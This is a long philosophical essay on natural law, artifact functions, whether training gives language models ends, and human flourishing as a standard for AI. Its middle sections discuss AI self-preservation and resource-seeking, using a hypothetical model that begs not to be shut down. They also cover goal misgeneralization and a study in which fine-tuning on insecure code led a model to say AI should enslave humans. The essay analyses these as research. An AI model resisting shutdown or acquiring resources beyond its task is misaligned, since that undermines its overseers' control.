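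On the newer view, marriage itself is one of the basic goods, so evidence about children cannot show that it isn't worth having for its own sake. But no argument can derive its value for someone who doesn't see it. Finnis left marriage off his 1980 list of seven basic goods but added it later. Grisez's account allows a self-evident good to be discovered this late, because by "self-evident" he means that a truth cannot be derived from anything prior, not that everyone knows it. A child, for example, may know that rust is found on metal without knowing that it is an oxide. But the account also lets critics say that they have looked and found a different good.

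Corvino (2011), in *What Marriage Isn't*, opposes the newer view of marriage but calls the article by Girgis and colleagues its most detailed and accessible summary to date. Their argument still relies heavily on the biological function of sexual organs, as an older natural lawyer's would. They can say that we use biology only to identify which unions are bodily, and that we recognize by practical reason that such a union is good. But then appealing to biology cannot persuade anyone who does not see that such a union is good.

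Both views leave room for human decisions. Aquinas says lawmakers derive some laws from natural law as conclusions and others by filling in details, as a builder must decide the particular shape of a house. A legislature can decide how couples register a marriage or divide their property. A school exists for the sake of knowledge. A government can close every school or change how schools teach, and knowledge will still be worth having, but few people would infer from this that schools have a nature that law cannot change. If marriage is like a school, people may redesign it to serve love, care and children better. Girgis and colleagues think marriage is like knowledge, and that only its legal form is like a school.

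### Whether law has a necessary function

Some philosophers have similarly hoped to find properties that law itself could not lack, as water could not fail to be H₂O. But traditional natural law views treat human law, though not the moral law, as an artifact. In *Why Legal Positivism (Again)?*, Leiter (2013) thinks the comparison with water should strike most philosophers as mad, because water has a distinctive microscopic structure, while people can make artifacts out of almost anything, and what counts as an artifact of some kind depends on changing interests.

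Leiter argues that supporting people who want to sit is not what makes something a chair. He has sat on the boxes in his new apartment and does not think this made them chairs, and a decorative chair is a chair even if nobody will ever sit on it. He raises the same objection to the suggestion that law is essentially for guiding conduct. Advertising, the rules of cricket and the order of the Catholic Mass also guide conduct, while some laws only commemorate national heroes. He concludes that the most we can have is a "conceptual snapshot" of law that serves our present concerns. He draws this lesson from repeated failures to find an essential feature of artifacts, and he invites anyone who knows of one to name it.

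Crowe (2014), in *Law as an Artifact Kind*, argues that makers' intentions cannot define law, because nobody designs customary law. Crowe imagines a fallen tree in a village that becomes a bench because workers sit on it at lunch until everyone regards it as one. On Crowe's account, an artifact that depends on acceptance in this way must also be *capable* of performing the function of its kind, even if it never does. A hollow tree stump that could never hold anyone is not a chair, even if everyone regards it as one. A decorative chair is still a chair, as long as it would bear someone's weight.

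For Crowe, the function of law is to mark what people may and may not do by creating a sense of obligation. He borrows Searle's example of a tribe whose boundary wall has decayed to a line of stones. The stones cannot stop anyone, but people still treat them as a boundary. A rule that nobody could come to regard as binding would not be law, just as the hollow stump was not a chair. Crowe's example is an act requiring parents to kill their eldest child or pay a small fine. If people have better reason to disobey a law but accept it only because they trust the legislature, it is still a law, but a defective one. He compares it to a bucket with holes patched with tape.

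Crowe can answer part of Leiter's challenge. He never says that guiding conduct is enough to make something law, so the rules of cricket are no problem for him. The commemorative statute is harder for him to explain, because lawyers treat it as law even though it cannot create an obligation. Crowe could say that law as a whole has the function, even if some laws do not, but his theory is about individual laws.

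Even if Crowe is right, law's function is necessary only in the way that iron is necessary for Aristotle's saw. A rule must be capable of binding people if it is to count as law. People could still stop having laws, or start using the word for something else, which is much of Leiter's point. The function also places few moral limits on law. Crowe admits that communities have accepted atrocious laws, and a tyrant's laws perform this function well if his subjects feel obliged to obey them.

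The philosopher Mark Murphy gives law a more demanding function. According to Fabra-Zamora's thesis, *Professor Murphy on Legal Defectiveness*, Murphy holds that law's characteristic activity is to provide commands backed by decisive reasons to obey. Murphy (2006), in *Natural Law Jurisprudence Defended*, distinguishes a strong thesis, that a law without such reasons is no law at all, from a weak one, that it is defective as law. He defends the weak thesis. On his account, the tyrant's laws are defective as laws even if people obey them willingly, because people only believe that they have decisive reasons to obey.

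This brings the human good back into the standard for law, but Murphy has to show that law's function is to provide good reasons and not just to appear to. A legislature that wants only obedience could deny this. *Defective, But Still Law* raises the further difficulty of what makes a defective law a law. Murphy could borrow an answer from opponents such as Leiter, a legal positivist who thinks a rule is law because of its source, such as a vote in parliament, whatever its merits. A malformed heart is still a heart because of its ancestry, and a bad statute could similarly be a law because of how it was passed, even if reasons to obey determine whether it is a good one.

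The same approach could explain why the woman in the example from Girgis and colleagues is not married to an inanimate object. If being married means taking on obligations to a spouse, a lamp cannot be married, even if the law registers the marriage, because it cannot take on obligations. But two men can, and so can the bachelor brothers, or Joe, Jim and John. Anyone who wants to count some of these relationships as marriages and not others needs a view about which relationships are good for people.

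## Whether training gives a language model an end of its own

A bad statute, like a slow clock, fails to do something people want or need it to do. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text in programs such as ChatGPT, is harder to classify. People make it, but nobody writes down how it will answer a given question. Its dispositions come from training, which some philosophers compare to the natural selection that gave hearts their function. If the comparison holds, a language model may have ends that come from its history rather than from anyone's wishes.

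### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain training with an imaginary program that gives people credit scores. Its programmers feed it old cases and compare its scores with the ones human assessors gave. The program then changes its weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats. Cappelen and Dever note that the same network, trained on different data, could have become a program for guessing people's political views or favourite films.

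Language models start by learning to predict text. The training program shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. For each weight, the program calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would rise if the weight increased. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

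new weight = old weight − step size × slope

After one step, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, which lowers the error to 1.56. Engineers repeat this process, called gradient descent, over an enormous amount of text.

Most developers then train the model on people's preferences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) describes the steps. Developers choose prompts that the model might answer badly, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one true answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and workers rank the answers by norms such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores.

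The papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) says in section 98 that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". The comparison fits because developers set the conditions and then find out what develops. But a gardener starts with a seed that already has a nature, and a tomato seed will produce a tomato plant or nothing. Even Antiphon's planted bed contained wood that could sprout. A network starts with random weights, which don't determine whether it will end up scoring loans or recommending films.

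### What an imposed end requires

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, classes AI systems as artifacts, like a bed, rather than natural things, like an oak. Their ends therefore come from outside, through design, training and deployment. AI systems also have layers. Chips are the matter of a computer, the computer is the matter of a trained model, and the model is the matter of a service that some institution runs. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

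Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which serve some further goal. Many researchers in AI safety expect capable systems to acquire resources, gain power and keep themselves running, because doing so helps with almost any task. Fourie thinks some of these tendencies follow by hypothetical necessity, meaning that they are necessary if the system is to reach a given end, just as Aristotle's saw must be made of iron if it is to cut.

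Suppose a court tells an AI system to transcribe 10,000 hours of recordings in ten days. The system runs on one server, which can transcribe 500 hours a day, so it would finish only half by the deadline. To finish on time, it needs a second server, and both servers must stay on, since each day that one is switched off leaves 500 hours untranscribed. The court's instruction therefore requires the system to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, though nobody told it to do either.

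Other tendencies arise by accident. Fourie recalls Aristotle's discussion of chance, in which a man goes to market for other reasons and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. For example, a shop might use a model to answer customers' emails, and the model's training data might include many novels in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off. When an engineer types that she will shut the model down at midnight, it emails everyone on the mailing list a plea not to be switched off. The novelists wanted to move their readers, the shop wanted to answer its customers, and the engineer wanted to give notice. Nobody intended the plea, and it doesn't help the shop's customers.

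The two cases look alike but need different remedies. If the court allows twenty days, the system no longer needs a second server. An easier task would not prevent the plea from the shop's model, because the plea was never a way to complete the task. The shop would do better to disconnect the mailing list.

However, hypothetical necessity explains less than Fourie's account requires. A saw must be made of iron, but it is the smith who obtains the iron. Similarly, the court's deadline may require a second server, but that doesn't explain why the system would rent one. Training must also have given the system a disposition to find whatever a task lacks, and someone must have given it a means of payment. The second server isn't strictly necessary either, since the system could ask the court for more time.

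Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of complex artifacts instead of trying to eliminate them like bugs. He still considers harmful behaviour unacceptable, and he recommends limiting what systems can do and, for now, shortening the period over which they plan. For example, a system that considers only one recording at a time has no use for a second server.

But a measure like this can eliminate a particular tendency. If the court asks for as many recordings as one server can transcribe, renting a second one no longer serves the end. Fourie seems right about instrumental goals as a class, because new tasks will bring new requirements and nobody can foresee every accident. He is too pessimistic about individual cases, provided that a system's behaviour follows the end people give it, which depends on what training produces.

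### Whether training selects

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the selected-effect account from hearts to language models. It proposes that an arrangement of weights gets its function from what it did to reduce error during training. That function would explain why the arrangement is there, and the arrangement could malfunction.

The difficulty is that natural selection needs a population in which some animals leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent improves a single network without eliminating worse ones. It calculates how to improve the network and then changes it, much as a piano tuner tightens a string until the note is right.

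A broader version of the account may avoid this difficulty. Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that functions don't require copying. Connections between brain cells don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them functions. He says the same of learning by trial and error, as when an infant discovers that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to outlast or outreproduce others in a population.

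Without a restriction, this account would give functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, excludes the rocks by defining a population as a collection whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Conley (2020), in a review of *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, had already questioned an earlier form of this answer. If a machine shakes the rocks in a container until they grind one another down, they affect one another's chances of lasting, but their hardness still has no function.

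To apply Garson's theory to a language model, we have to decide what the members of the population are. If developers train several networks and release the best, the networks form a population, but the developers select them, as a breeder selects dogs. Within a single network, the weights do not compete to survive, because every weight lasts until the end of training and only its value changes.

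The best candidates are the model's dispositions to answer in particular ways. When workers reward polite answers, polite answers become more likely and rude ones have to become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. Competing dispositions therefore affect one another's chances, as Garson requires.

This part of training resembles the infant's cry, since the model produces several answers and those that earn a reward become more common. Learning to predict text resembles it less, because the model doesn't try out different answers. The passage supplies the right word, and the program adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. *Learning and selection* (2008) similarly concludes that some learning is selection but much of it is not. Garson presents his theory as one of biological functions and says that failing to cover artifacts would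 be no objection to it. The theory allows language models to have functions, but he does not claim that they have any.

Other theories do not require a population. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks three processes can determine what counts as success for a system: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the system's own persistence. Training on people's preferences is a form of learning from feedback. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses Garson's complaint that Millikan's theory leaves out behaviour that animals learn through reward. But as with the amulet, Millikan could trace the function of a model's politeness to its makers' intention to satisfy users.

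So training probably does confer functions, on at least some reasonable theories. Whether these functions are the model's own ends is a further question, which an example from Cappelen and Dever helps to answer. People train wasps to find landmines by lacing explosives with sugar, so that the wasps learn to fly towards the smell of TNT. Sugar works as a reward because wasps needed food before anyone trained them.

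A language model's reward is a number that works as a reward only because developers wrote a program that adjusts the model's weights to increase it. If the reward is higher for polite answers, putting a minus sign in front of it would make the same program train rudeness just as efficiently, and nothing about training suggests that this would be worse for the model. The functions that training gives a model therefore look like ends that developers impose indirectly. Developers can change them by rewarding something else.

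Basl and Sandler describe a young musician whose goal came from her parents but was still her own. She, however, has a life that music can make better or worse. Something similar may be true of a language model if it has experiences that can go well or badly, but being trained with rewards is not evidence that it has such experiences.

### Truth, approval and three candidates for an end

Coelho Mollo and Millière use functions for a different purpose, to explain how a model's words could be about anything. They start from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to send replies. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

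Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people have never seen enriched uranium either and can still talk about it, because they learned the word from others. But they think meaning also requires that it be possible to get things wrong. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that is judged against the text. Training on people's preferences can add another function, stating facts, because the people rating its answers reward true ones. A model that then says Lyon is the capital of France fails at that function, however fluent the sentence. They aren't sure that training counts as selection, but they think learning may be enough to give a model a function.

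Their argument has a gap, because workers reward the answers they *believe* are true. If most of them believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains, training will reward a model for repeating the myth. Asking whether the model's function is to state facts or to win approval is like asking whether a frog's tongue is for catching flies or small dark things. If past rewards determine the function, winning approval is the better candidate, because approved answers were rewarded even when they were false.

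*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that theories of this kind explain what a state means in a system that already uses its states to guide behaviour, so they take for granted the organisation whose origin someone might want to explain. A network with random weights has no such organisation when training begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside whether models understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what they have gained if their result isn't evidence of understanding. Their result also leaves open whether correct answers are good for the model, since a standard of correctness doesn't imply that they are.

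Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also think that a model's function goes beyond prediction (*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, 2024). They point out that people use language models to tell jokes and give advice, and that not just any next token would satisfy them. That seems right, but it means the standard comes from what users want.

Cappelen and Dever ask what sort of end could help to determine what an AI system's outputs mean. They list three candidates without choosing between them:

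- the function that its designers intended
- its own survival, or whatever corresponds to survival for such a system
- the goal of the people and the system taken as a whole

The credit-scoring program's designers presumably intended it to predict who would repay a loan. It is less clear what would count as the program's survival. A bank might store the weights and never use them again, run a thousand copies, or replace the program with a better version under the same name. The bank and the program together may aim at profitable lending, but it is hard to say whether the system they form includes Lucie, the applicant they turn down.

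Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring the end that would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible rule for working out what a score means, but it serves the interpreters. Even if assuming that a program aims at survival were the best way to understand it, that would not show that survival was good for the program.

### A coin in the wrong place

An early experiment with game-playing programs shows why it helps to separate the designers' aim, the training signal and the behaviour a system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that choose actions) to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers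 moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

The researchers wanted agents that collect coins and rewarded them for doing so, but the agents learned to run to the right. The fault lay in the training levels, where running right earned the reward as well as seeking the coin did, and not in the reward itself. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread across the last fifth of the level did well wherever the coin was. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that moved rightwards at random got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by luck.

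Theories of function differ on what the running was for. The cybernetic account identifies a behaviour's goal by where the behaviour is heading, so the goal of the running was the right-hand end of the level. On a selected-effect account broad enough to cover training, the running was for getting coins, since it persisted only because it led to them. On this account, an agent that runs past a coin fails at what its behaviour is for, even though it does exactly what it learned to do.

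Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they leave, although evolution favoured leaving more. People who decide not to have children don't seem to be malfunctioning. One might conclude that an agent's own end is whatever it pursues, not what its training rewarded.

The comparison shows that nobody imposed this end in the ordinary sense, since nobody wanted the agents to run to the right. But an end can be unintended without being the agent's own. Walkers can wear a path that nobody planned, and the path still has no interests. A childless woman can say what she values in her life and be disappointed if she loses it, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a level has lost nothing, as far as anyone can tell.

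*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows a similar gap in a language model. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the requests in the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

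The training examples were only about code, and the code was the same in both versions. The difference presumably came from what the examples implied about someone who would write such code without a warning. Developers can easily change what they train a model to do, but may not know which other dispositions the change will bring.

### Machines that do not make themselves

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that AI systems have no ends of their own, whatever they learn. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), he contrasts them with living things, much as Coyne did with cars. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, so a cell has something at stake in what it does, and its goals arise from this constant rebuilding. An algorithm gets its goals from outside and runs on hardware that it neither builds nor repairs.

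This develops Kant's contrast between the tree and the watch, and it describes present language models well. Their weights can sit on a disk for ten years without changing. It also describes a system that keeps itself running for the reason Fourie gives. The court's system needs to stay on only to finish its transcripts, whereas a bacterium takes in food in order to go on living.

Jaeger's argument allows an artifact to have ends, as long as it keeps making itself after people first make it, as the synthetic bacterium does. A computer system might come closer to this than a language model does now if it sold translations, paid its electricity bills from the proceeds, ordered new chips when old ones failed and directed robots to install them. Its dependence on people to manufacture the chips would not by itself rule out an end of its own, since a tapeworm also depends on its host for food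 and shelter. Jaeger could more plausibly object that the system would only replace its parts, whereas a tapeworm builds its own body from what it eats.

Self-maintenance may also be the wrong test, and not only because of hurricanes. A patient whose breathing and circulation depend on machines does much less to keep himself alive than he used to, yet he has as many ends as before because he still wants things. His cells still maintain themselves, but that isn't why we think he has ends. If an AI system wanted things as he does, it could have ends of its own without growing or feeding. So Jaeger gives a good reason to deny that language models have the kind of end a bacterium has, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine could have the kind a person has.

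### One ultimate end or almost any goal

If a machine did want things, we might hope that enough intelligence would lead it to want what is good. Aquinas offers some grounds for this hope. He argues that a person can have only one ultimate end at a time, because an ultimate end must leave nothing further to desire. She wants everything else for the sake of that end, though she need not have it in mind each time, just as a traveller need not think of his destination at every step. On this view, even a miser pursues money for the sake of fulfilment.

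The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to say the opposite. According to his orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A system might surpass every human in intelligence and have only one final goal, to increase the number of paperclips. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent.

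Bostrom and Aquinas disagree less than they seem to. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Aquinas knew that people can use such skill for bad ends, and he says that someone who plans robberies well has false prudence. Bostrom allows that there might be moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being. But he argues that a system could be extremely good at finding means without being rational in that fuller sense.

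Aquinas and Bostrom differ over whether better understanding would correct a bad end. Aquinas thinks the miser is mistaken about what would fulfil him, so reason could in principle show him his mistake. Bostrom's paperclip maker need not be mistaken about anything, because fulfilment isn't its goal. Aquinas could reply that such a machine has no will, and that however cleverly it steers, someone else directs it to its target, as an archer directs an arrow. This reply protects his claim about rational wills, but the claim then gives no reason to expect that better understanding would correct the end of a machine without one.

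Bostrom's thesis concerns possibility rather than likelihood, and a model that learns from human writing may well acquire dispositions closer to ours than a liking for paperclips. But the CoinRun agents learned to avoid obstacles skilfully without learning to pursue the coin, so a system's skill alone is a poor guide to what it will use that skill for. If the court replaces its transcription system with a more intelligent one, it may get transcripts sooner, but someone will still have to decide which witnesses' names to leave out.

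## Human flourishing as the standard for AI systems

Whoever decides which names the court's system leaves out could go by what the people involved want or by what is good for them. Developers who train AI systems on people's preferences have in effect chosen to go by what people want. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas recommend going by what is good for people. They would judge an AI system as they judge a bridle, by the human good it ultimately serves, so it matters less to them whether the system also has a purpose of its own.

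### Three complaints about preferences

Suppose a widower called Martin has dinner with his sister every Friday. One week he asks an AI assistant to write her an excuse, because he would rather stay home and talk to the assistant. Soon he asks every week.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach. On this approach, Martin's values are his preferences. Each outcome has a number for how much he prefers it, and an AI system is aligned with him if it acts to make that number as high as possible. If he prefers to stay in, an aligned assistant writes a convincing excuse.

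A natural law theorist can object that preferences are an unstable, insufficient and circular foundation for values. Martin's preferences are unstable, since on Friday he wants to stay in and on Saturday he wishes he had gone out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also adapt to what is available, so after a year of evenings at home he may no longer want company. An assistant that aims to satisfy his preferences may also change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are a good enough guide in narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade comfort against time.

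Human preferences are an insufficient standard for AI systems because satisfying them may harm the person who has them, or someone else. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

The charge of circularity is aimed at a common attempt to repair the preference-based view, in which developers ask what Martin would want if he were better informed and more reflective. This requires a standard for reflecting well. Either that standard comes from Martin's own preferences, so that preferences are justified only by further preferences, or it comes from something else, in which case preferences were not the foundation.

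These complaints show that preferences are an unreliable guide to what is good for people, but not that preferences have no authority. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the surgeon knows more medicine and is sure the operation would help. A natural law theorist can allow for this by counting the power to direct one's own life among the human goods. But then Martin's choice to stay at home carries some weight even if it is a bad one.

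### Triangles, hearts and bones

Natural lawyers hold that the standard for AI systems should come from what human beings are, which nobody can change by decree. They would compare this to a child who draws a triangle with four sides. She has drawn it wrongly, whatever anyone prefers, because triangles have three. On their view, a heart that does not pump is likewise defective and not just unusual.

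The triangle example doesn't help much. Geometry determines what a triangle is, but it gives the child no reason to draw one. Her drawing is wrong only because she meant to draw a triangle, and the same lines might be fine if she had meant to draw a kite.

The heart is a closer comparison, since on most theories its function is to pump blood regardless of what anyone intends. A critic can object that bones, like feathers, have several functions, since they support the body and make blood cells. Human minds also differ from one another, and a society would be worse off if everyone thought alike.

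The natural law theorist can reply that several functions are no less objective than one, and that human nature allows many temperaments. Both replies seem right, but they make the standard harder to apply. Martin may be naturally solitary or depressed, and what the assistant should do depends on which. Psychology can help tell the two apart, but only if we already have some idea of which solitary lives go well.

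Even a complete account of Martin's good would not by itself set a standard for the assistant. A heart that doesn't pump fails as a heart, but an assistant that keeps Martin at home doesn't fail as a human being, because it isn't one. His good is relevant to the assistant because people build and use assistants to help people like him. If the natural lawyer is right about human beings, the content of the standard is objective, but the assistant's makers and users still impose it.

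### Stealing and scapegoats

The philosopher Iason Gabriel considered a similar standard in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He lists a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and objective interests among the things an AI system might follow. Objective interests include health, shelter, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he thinks people disagree about them less than one might expect. A system that served these interests would not help users harm themselves.

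Gabriel objects that something can be in a person's interest even if they aren't entitled to it. A theft may benefit the thief, and blaming an innocent man may serve a whole community if it calms a mob. Gabriel concludes by recommending that we look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

A natural law theorist might answer that these examples count only against adding up interests. The thief acts against the human good by the act of stealing itself. Using an innocent man as a mere means is contrary to his good as a person, so we should rule it out before comparing any totals.

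A hungry thief who eats the bread he stole is better fed. Even if, as Aristotle would say, the injustice harms him more than the bread helps him, the theft is surely wrong because of what he does to the baker. We also know from human nature that death is bad for an innocent man. But the claim that nobody may kill him to stop a mob from killing others is about what people owe one another, and it does not obviously follow from a more detailed description of human nature. Gabriel seems right that an AI system needs a standard of justice as well as an account of what benefits people.

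### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system should act only where these wishes agree.

The natural lawyer finds the same circle here, since we would need to know already which changes of character improve us.

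The criticism is partly unfair. If Martin is about to drink from a bottle that contains bleach, we don't need a theory of the human good to work out what he would want if he knew. "The people we wished we were" doesn't appeal to an outside standard either, since the wishes are our own. But the proposal has a different weakness, which is that a man who wishes he were more ruthless would presumably become more ruthless under Yudkowsky's procedure. Yudkowsky could hope that such wishes would fade with knowledge, or that too few people share them to affect the outcome. The natural lawyer can say more simply that the man is wrong about what a good man is, however steadily he wishes to be ruthless.

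### Intelligent tools

The classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), a paper for the Lyceum Project, that people flourish by freely using their capacities for reason, social life and communication. In their view, technology promotes flourishing when it helps people use these capacities together, and degrades flourishing when it gets in the way. They conclude that we should develop AI systems as "intelligent tools".

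At work, such tools would extend what people can do instead of systematically replacing them. In politics, they could help the citizens of a large modern state deliberate together. Ober and Tasioulas also propose a qualified right to a human decision. The law would forbid machines to make some decisions and let people opt out of or appeal against others. They don't think tools should be friends. By their standard, an assistant should help Martin write to his sister rather than take her place.

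Like other followers of Aristotle, they answer Hume by building value into their description of human nature. The description draws on literature and history as well as biology, and they leave it open to revision. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle disagreements about value, which become disagreements about how to describe human nature.

Ober and Tasioulas also doubt that a general artificial intelligence, with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could be properly attuned to human morality. They hold that a different nature brings a different morality, and they cite the Olympian gods, whose conduct is often grotesque by human standards. However, a thing can conform to a human standard without being subject to human morality. A guide dog, for example, doesn't share our nature but keeps its owner out of traffic. The dog's reliability depends on training and on a fairly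 simple task, though, so we can't assume that a system able to do everything a person can would be as reliable.

### The role of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a standard between a user's wishes and the whole human good. They observe that people who rate an AI system's answers usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. In Geach's terms, the raters judge whether it is a good answer of a certain kind. Their ratings therefore provide little evidence about what is good for the user over several years.

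They would instead align each system with the norms of its social role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those norms. A program that marks homework would follow different norms from one that advises patients. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Martin's assistant could write the first excuse without comment, as a good secretary would. By the tenth, a good secretary who knew him might ask whether anything was wrong.

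MacIntyre's appeal to roles had trouble with the slave-trader, who can fill his role excellently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a better answer, because slaves would never agree to the norms of slave-trading. But some of the people a role affects, such as small children and later generations, can't take part in a negotiation. Those who can will also need reasons to offer one another. Martin's sister, for example, might argue that an assistant shouldn't encourage people to withdraw from their families because isolation is bad for them. She would be appealing to human flourishing, but as one party to an agreement she couldn't settle the matter alone.

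### A company's constitution and a pope's warning

Anthropic trains its language model Claude using a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version took principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants Claude to have the values described there.

Anthropic treats flourishing as one of several considerations for Claude. It wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It draws this guidance from humanity's accumulated wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, not from a theory of human nature. It uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether there is a universal ethics behind them. For now, it asks Claude to put a very high priority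 on not undermining human oversight, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing.

A natural law theorist would object that these values rest on a company's say-so. Anthropic can rewrite the document whenever it likes, but its authority explains only why the document mentions loneliness, not why loneliness is bad for Martin. If Anthropic's reasons are good, they would be just as good coming from anyone else. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the values as its own, but acknowledges that training on the document shapes this endorsement and so makes it weak evidence that the values are right. This seems correct, since a pupil's agreement is weaker evidence when the teacher could simply have produced it.

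Pope Leo XIV is more concerned with who decides what makes AI moral. Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical* (2026) reports that in *Magnifica Humanitas* he denies that AI is a morally neutral tool, because its design matters as well as its use. He also writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. AI tends to amplify the power of those who already have economic power, and he calls for shared standards of social justice.

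A pope who believes natural law is objective still has reason to care who chooses a machine's values, because fallible people must interpret that law before they can apply it to a machine. A few engineers who interpreted it correctly would give the machine the right values. But they may misread human nature, and if they answer to nobody, the people harmed by the mistake cannot correct it. The Church can also misinterpret natural law, and it spent centuries revising what it thought the law implied about loans.

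### Scoring answers for flourishing

If flourishing is the standard, we might want to measure how well AI systems meet it. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of flourishing to 28 language models. Most of the questions have a definite right answer and come from existing tests, such as medical and personal finance exams. The rest ask for advice, such as how to handle a moral problem.

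Each model gets three scores in each dimension:

- an objective score, which is the percentage of factual or multiple-choice questions it answers correctly
- a subjective score for its advice on that dimension
- a tangential score for its advice on other dimensions, where that advice turns out to be relevant to this one

Other language models judge the advice, each playing an expert in one dimension. They use 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person could act on the advice. If a model advises Martin to discuss his savings with his sister, the judge for relationships scores that answer too.

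Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of the faith dimension. The geometric mean is the cube root of 74 × 43 × 25, or about 43, while the ordinary average is about 47. Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven dimensions in the same way.

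| Dimension | o3 | Average of the 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Character and virtue | 87 | 58 |
| Close social relationships | 79 | 67 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 68 | 65 |
| Meaning and purpose | 66 | 56 |
| Mental and physical health | 83 | 72 |
| Financial and material stability | 88 | 81 |
| Faith and spirituality | 43 | 35 |
| Overall | 72 | 60 |

o3 had the highest overall score, 72, and a small version of Meta's Llama had the lowest, 44. No model came near 90 overall, the threshold Hilliard and colleagues chose for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They ran each model only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance. Developers have since released much stronger models.

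The more important limits concern what the test measures. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, so the scores do not measure whether any model made anyone's life better. Many of the questions test knowledge, so a model can earn points on faith by correctly answering factual questions about the world's religions, and on meaning by answering questions from a philosophy test. The multiple-choice questions on character require the model to judge whether each of two actions is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020, so they test agreement with public opinion rather than flourishing.

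Another reason for doubt is that one of the judges was GPT-4o mini, which scored 6 per cent on those questions about character, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25. A score that far below chance may reflect trouble with the format more than a lack of moral knowledge, but it is still a reason to doubt the model's judgments. The rules also give the minimum score both to harmful advice and to advice that defers instead of answering. A model that only tells a man with chest pains to see a doctor could therefore score as badly as one that tells him to go for a run. Hilliard and colleagues say that knowing when to defer to human experts is outside the test's scope.

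### Who interprets the human good

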